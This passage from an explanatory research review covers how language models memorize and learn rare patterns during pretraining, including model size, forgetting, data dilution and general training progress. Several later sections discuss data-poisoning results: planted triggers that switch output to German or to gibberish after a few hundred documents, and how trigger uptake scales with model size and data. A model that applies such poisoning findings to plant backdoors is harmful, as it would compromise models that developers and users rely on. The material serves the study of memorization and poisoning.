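To find the best position, Bergsma and colleagues tested finished models on their own training batches in the original order. A lower loss on a batch than on unseen text means the model has retained something from it. In one run, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, and the model retained the most from the batches just before the drop. They then trained ten models with 610 million parameters, each with the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of the run. The model that saw this text where retention was highest did best on code. This was also true when the rate decayed linearly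 to a tenth of its peak or to zero.

Bergsma and colleagues use this to explain a result from Meta's Llama 3 models. Finishing the training with school mathematics problems greatly improved the 8-billion-parameter model on similar problems, but didn't help the 405-billion-parameter model. For the larger model, this final phase used 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million, so it lasted only about three updates, while the learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero.

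## Why do larger and better-trained models need fewer exposures?

The number of exposures needed to learn a pattern depends on the model as well as on the pattern and the training settings. The formula for learning speed accounted only for the last two. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so at each exposure a larger model has both more parameters and more knowledge from the rest of the data. The extra parameters seem to help mainly by slowing the forgetting of rare patterns between exposures, while progress on other data helps by leaving less of the pattern to learn. Either benefit could hide the effect of dilution in experiments that increase model size and data together.

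### Larger models memorize faster

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters repeatedly on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They counted a token as memorized if the model ranked it first among all possible next tokens. Larger models needed fewer passes through the text to memorize 90% of it, even at the same learning rate. Size made almost no difference to how soon the models memorized 40% of it, so size matters most for the tokens that are hardest to memorize.

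Tirumala and colleagues also took partly trained models, trained them once on new text, and then returned to the usual data. The memorized fraction of the new text fell quickly and then levelled off, settling higher in larger models. Some of that difference probably isn't memory, because a better model's top prediction is also right more often in text it has never seen.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested whether larger models memorize more text or are just better at guessing it. They gave GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters the beginnings of sequences from their shared training corpus and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. In a sample that favoured repeated text, each tenfold increase in size raised the reproduced fraction by 19 percentage points. The GPT-Neo model with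 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the sequences, while a GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on other web text, completed about 6%. So the larger GPT-Neo models had memorized more and were not just better at guessing. But they had also learned the rest of the corpus better, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of how well a model has learned the corpus overall.

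### How small models lose a rare task

Huang and colleagues propose that size helps because a larger model keeps part of what it learns from each example of a rare task and builds on it when the next one arrives. In a small model, they suggest, updates for common tasks undo that learning before then.

Their simplest example has one neuron and two unrelated tasks. The neuron can point towards the common task, towards the rare one, or somewhere in between. Suppose an update on the rare task has turned it slightly away from the common task. After G updates on the common task,

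remaining angle ≈ starting angle × (1 − 2η)^G

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, the neuron keeps 82% of the angle after 10 common updates and 13% after 100. In the earlier model of gain and loss, this corresponds to a fraction of 2η lost per step. A second neuron solves the problem because each task can then have its own. When Huang and colleagues trained such networks with the rare task in 10% of the samples, the common task took over a single neuron, but two neurons learned both tasks.

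In wider networks, what matters is how much of the common tasks the network has yet to learn. For a network that learns a mixture of linear regression tasks, the paper proves that

length of the common tasks' gradient ≤ 2√(λδ)

Here δ is the loss that remains on the common tasks, and λ depends on the strongest feature in those tasks. A wide network can bring δ close to zero, after which the common tasks hardly change its parameters. A narrow network can't reduce δ that far, so the common tasks keep changing its parameters however long training lasts.

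To observe the forgetting, the researchers trained networks on 32 such tasks and withheld the rarest for up to 1,280 updates at a time. They then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, which kept the task's overall share at about 0.06%. Narrow networks learned the task from each batch and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks kept what they learned and built on it. In a separate test, tasks that a network was too narrow to learn in 100,000 updates remained unlearned even after a million.

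### A made-up task in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models with about 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted examples of an invented task. They assigned the numbers 0 to 99 to 100 randomly chosen tokens. Each example consisted of two of these tokens and a third that showed whether the first had the smaller number. The models never saw the numbers, so they had to infer the order from the comparisons. The researchers used half of the 10,000 possible examples for training and half for testing. A second task used addition instead of comparison, with sums starting again from 0 after 99.

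The frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one in every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies, and they also did better on test examples, so they had learned the rule and not just the training examples. But even the lowest frequency still gives 5,000 exposures in a full run, and one example per batch gives 50,000, about ten for each training example. This rule is much harder than the gibberish trigger that models learned from 250 documents.

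Comparing models with the same loss on ordinary text best separates the effect of size from that of training progress. When each batch contained 10 to 100 examples of the comparison task, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve. Larger models reached a given loss sooner but were no better at the task when they did. With one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving at the task one after another, while the larger ones continued. So size seems to have a benefit of its own only when the task is rare for the model.

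To test retention, Huang and colleagues kept the frequency of examples constant and changed only how they were grouped. They inserted one example in every batch, or 10 in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long gaps raised the loss on the task. When they compared model sizes using 100 examples every 100 batches, larger models retained more between insertions.

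These experiments only partly separate interference from a lack of capacity. If capacity were the only limit, the grouping shouldn't have mattered, because the model, the total number of examples and their share were all the same. The higher loss with long gaps suggests forgetting, but longer gaps also meant that more examples arrived in the same update, and the tests with the German-switching trigger showed that putting more examples in one update wastes some of them. The direct measurements of gains fading between injections are better evidence of forgetting. However, in an older experiment on a model with 125 million parameters, Tirumala and colleagues found that changing the spacing between repetitions shifted the final level of memorization by only about 0.001, which is evidence against interference.

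In the theory of Huang and colleagues, lack of capacity causes interference. When a network is too narrow to finish learning the common tasks, those tasks keep changing its parameters, which prevents it from learning the rare task. The theory therefore explains how training produces the threshold frequency that was derived from the capacity argument for the best possible learner.

The researchers also looked for interference in the neurons most involved in the comparison task by measuring how well the gradient from ordinary text aligned with the task's gradient, where 0 means unrelated. The alignment was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and nearly 0 (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model. They interpret any alignment as interference, but a positive value means that ordinary text was pushing in the task's direction. The measurement shows that ordinary text and the task share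 neurons in the small model, but it is weaker evidence that one undoes the other.

Another reason for caution is that all the models used the same peak learning rate, 0.0003, although developers usually give small models a higher one. That choice may explain some of the small models' difficulty. Huang and colleagues also point out that they didn't test very large models, models trained on far more data than usual, or extremely low frequencies.

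If their explanation is right, large models come closer to not forgetting at all, and without forgetting, only the number of exposures matters. For the same pattern and training corpus, learning could then depend on the pattern's share of the loss in a small model and on the number of exposures in a large one.

### Progress on the rest of the data

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) studied progress separately by withholding the training signal for one skill while the model kept learning everything else. The models had up to 7 billion parameters and were trained on chess and Othello games, molecules written as strings of characters, nested brackets, and web text. All the text stayed in the input, but the loss left out a chosen fraction of the predictions that required the skill. In chess, the main skill was responding to check,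 which comes up in about 7% of positions.

They compared models at equal background loss, which is the average loss on held-out text apart from the withheld predictions. It measures how far a model's general training has progressed. For chess, competence q is the probability the model gives to legal escapes from check, divided by the total for legal escapes and moves that leave the king in danger. The paper expresses competence in logits, which here means the logarithm of the odds:

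logit = ln(q / (1 − q))

A competence of 50% is 0 logits, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. Each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

When a model with 9.7 million parameters learned from only 10% of the in-check predictions, it reached 70% competence only when its background loss was 0.40 lower than a normally trained model needed. Removing the same number of predictions at random caused no delay. The delay hardly depended on model size. From 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.29 to 0.49 depending on the level of competence, and changed by at most 0.03 for each tenfold increase in size. Size also made little difference at equal progress in the more frequent settings of the comparison task.

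Marosi and Antal also compared two ways of reducing a skill's share of the loss. They either kept 10% of the in-check predictions at full weight or kept all of them at a weight of 0.1. At equal background loss, competence differed by only 0.009 logits. The model with the reduced weight had learned from ten times as many in-check positions, so the raw number of exposures can't have determined the result. The earlier formula for weighted patterns predicts this, because a weight of 0.1 makes each exposure's gradient a tenth as large.

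The equivalence may not hold for very rare patterns. Even after thinning, a batch of 131,000 tokens would contain about 930 in-check predictions. If a pattern appears in only one batch in thousands and has parameters of its own, Adam takes nearly the same step regardless of the weight on its loss. A weight of 0.1 should then slow learning much less than removing nine tenths of the examples.

The rest of the corpus also teaches part of the skill, and Marosi and Antal put a number on this. If f is the fraction of the skill's predictions that the model learns from, its log odds in a given position differ from those of a normally trained model by

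ln((f + τ) / (1 + τ))

where τ is the contribution of the rest of the corpus, relative to that of the skill's own examples. If the rest taught nothing, keeping 10% would lower the log odds by 2.3. With the τ of about 0.15 that they measured early in chess training, the reduction is only 1.5. Later in training τ was about 0.015, which gives 2.2. The other data still taught the model something about check, but the skill's own examples were improving normally trained models much faster.

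This formula uses the same reasoning as the example of Canberra and Sydney, treating a prediction as a weighted frequency among the examples that bear on it. With no adjustable parameters, the formula closely predicted the results for check and for a 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge of capital cities. It was off by 0.26 to 1.7 logits for six other skills, so it isn't a general law.

### What a missing skill costs later

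In a second set of experiments, Marosi and Antal withheld all of a skill's predictions and restored them at different points in training. They did the same with an arbitrary rule, made by applying one fixed permutation to the names of the correct moves. When learned from scratch, the two rules were equally hard to within 6%. The table shows roughly how many in-check positions the smallest chess model needed before it gave legal escapes, or the arbitrary rule's equivalents, a total probability of 0.6. These counts are the published token figures multiplied by 7.1%, the share of tokens at in-check positions.

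| Ordinary training beforehand | True rule | Arbitrary rule |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8.4 million | about the same |
| 77 million tokens | 2.0 million | 3.2 million |
| 145 million tokens | 880,000 | 2.2 million |
| 619 million tokens | 66,000 | 840,000 |

The required count for the true rule fell by a factor of more than 100, although the model's size and the rule stayed the same. The figures exclude a short warm-up, which contained none of the withheld predictions. In the main comparison, which started from six checkpoints at two model sizes, learning the arbitrary rule took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as learning the true one.

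The general relation has two parts. Let the acquisition loss be the background loss at which a normally trained model reaches the required competence. A model that got the examples back before this point mostly had to wait until its own background loss had fallen that far. Past this point, the cost depended on the surplus, which is the number of logits by which a normally trained model of the same size and background loss exceeds the required level. In chess,

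tokens needed ≈ 30% of the tokens needed from scratch × 10^(−1.12 × surplus)

A surplus of 1 logit reduces the tokens needed to about 2% of the number needed when training from scratch, and a surplus of 2 reduces them to about 0.2%. This percentage fell about tenfold per logit in web text too, and about fourfold for molecular strings. At equal surplus, it was also roughly half as large for a model ten times the size.

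The model needed few exposures because it had already learned most of the skill from other data. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games in which nobody was ever in check. When these models then faced a check, they ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for normally trained models. But they gave legal replies only about half of the total probability, while normally trained models gave them about 90%. They could already choose well among the legal replies, and mainly lacked the rule that a player in check has to deal with the check.

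The relation also held roughly at 7 billion parameters. Two models needed only 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens required from scratch when predictions about capital cities were restored at the last of six checkpoints. Learning an arbitrary assignment of capitals to countries took 12 times as many tokens as learning the true one. Neither model reached the required level within the training allowed when starting from any of the three earliest checkpoints.

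### Examples or updates?

These amounts of training data could reflect a minimum number of updates rather than of examples, since some of the restored skills took fewer than ten updates to learn. Marosi and Antal repeated the chess experiment with different batch sizes to check. In the slower cases, which took at least 25 updates with the usual batch of 64 sequences, the model needed 1.1 to 1.65 times as many tokens and 4.3 to 6.6 times as many updates with a batch of 16. The number of examples therefore stayed much closer to constant than the number of updates. With batches of 256, the model needed 1.5 to 2.2 times as many tokens, so very large batches wasted some of them.

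With plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, cutting the batch to a quarter of its size would make each example move the parameters four times as far, so the model would need only a quarter as many examples. The results therefore suggest that a well-prepared model is limited mainly by how much evidence it has seen about the missing rule, rather than by how far its parameters have to move. Smaller batches don't provide that evidence any faster. The result for the packed batches of trigger examples was closer to what we'd expect if only the number of updates mattered, perhaps because those examples were nearly identical, while every chess position is different.

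### Do arbitrary patterns benefit from progress?

Even the arbitrary chess rule needed only a tenth as many exposures as the model improved, perhaps because only its last step is arbitrary. The model has to recognize check and find the moves that escape it before it can give those moves their new names. Similarly, a planted trigger that switches the output to German relies on the ability to write German, which the model learns from other text.

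Once a model has the abilities that a pattern builds on, further training shouldn't help much. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that early and late Pythia checkpoints learned the German trigger equally fast. It also fits the results of Chang and colleagues, who inserted invented facts into the training data and found that the gain per exposure did not increase as a model trained on more tokens, although it was clearly higher in larger models. An early checkpoint of their 1-billion-parameter model behaved differently, which they take as a sign that models may need a minimum amount of pretraining before they can learn facts reliably.

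Learning from other text should help least with a random password, since no other text makes one password more likely than another. But related data can still teach a model the form of the task, which seems to be why frequent secret codes in bank customers' records made rarer ones easier to learn.

Earlier exposures to a pattern can also help a model learn it later, even if the model scores poorly on it after a long gap. Marosi and Antal compared chess models that had never learned to respond to check with models that had learned and then lost the skill. When both started from the same probability of legal moves, the models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the required level.

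The required count therefore depends on both the pattern and the model, which affects how we should interpret β. If the exposures in the table had been the last part of a longer run, β between the second and fourth rows would be about −1.6 for the true rule and −0.6 for the arbitrary one, because training on more chess games beforehand made both rules easier to learn. For the German trigger, the comparable figure is close to zero. So adding data can lower the required count, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on what the model learns from it.

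### Can size and progress hide dilution?

In compute-optimal training, a benefit from size can conceal a cost from dilution. Suppose the required count rises with the amount of data D and falls with model size M:

required count ∝ D^β / M^s

Here β describes dilution at a fixed model size, and s describes the benefit of size with the data fixed. If M grows in proportion to D, this becomes

required count ∝ D^(β − s)

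so an experiment of this kind measures only the difference between β and s. Judging by how many fewer copies the larger Hubble models of Wei and colleagues needed, s is about 0.7 for book passages and 0.6 for biographies. If β had the same values, the required count would be constant when models and data grew together. Yet at a fixed model size, 20 times as much data would raise it six- to eightfold.

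Slower forgetting could produce part of this cancellation. In the earlier model of gain and loss, the final strength depends on the exposures and on dN, the fraction lost per step times the number of steps. If forgetting slowed in proportion to model size, dN would stay the same in compute-optimal training. But a sevenfold larger model takes only about two to three times as long to forget a fact completely, by estimates based on Chang and colleagues' measurements, so dN would still grow. The larger gain per exposure in bigger models might offset that growth.

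Keeping the model size fixed doesn't remove the effect of training progress, because a model trained on more data is also a better model. In Hubble, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on fewer, so any benefit from progress would have offset part of the harm from dilution. The harm from dilution alone was therefore at least as large as the measured difference, unless progress makes passages harder to memorize.

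A hidden effect is less likely in the poisoning experiments. The Pythia test suggests that progress didn't make the German trigger easier to learn, so it probably didn't offset dilution in the runs with half and double the data either. Those runs also included a 600-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens and a 2-billion-parameter model trained on nearly as many, 20 billion. If size helped as much as it did with book passages, the larger model would have needed less than half as many planted documents. But the gibberish trigger took effect after similar numbers of documents across these runs, so size and dilution both seem to have small effects on it, though no run tested the 13-billion-parameter model on as little data as the small models.

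It is more plausible for passages that the effects of a larger model and a larger corpus cancel, and two existing Hubble models could test this. One has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, and the other has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion. If the larger corpus requires four times as many copies at a fixed model size, both models should memorize book passages after about the same number of copies. If it requires only twice as many, the larger model should need about half as many copies as the smaller one, even though dilution makes the passages harder to memorize.
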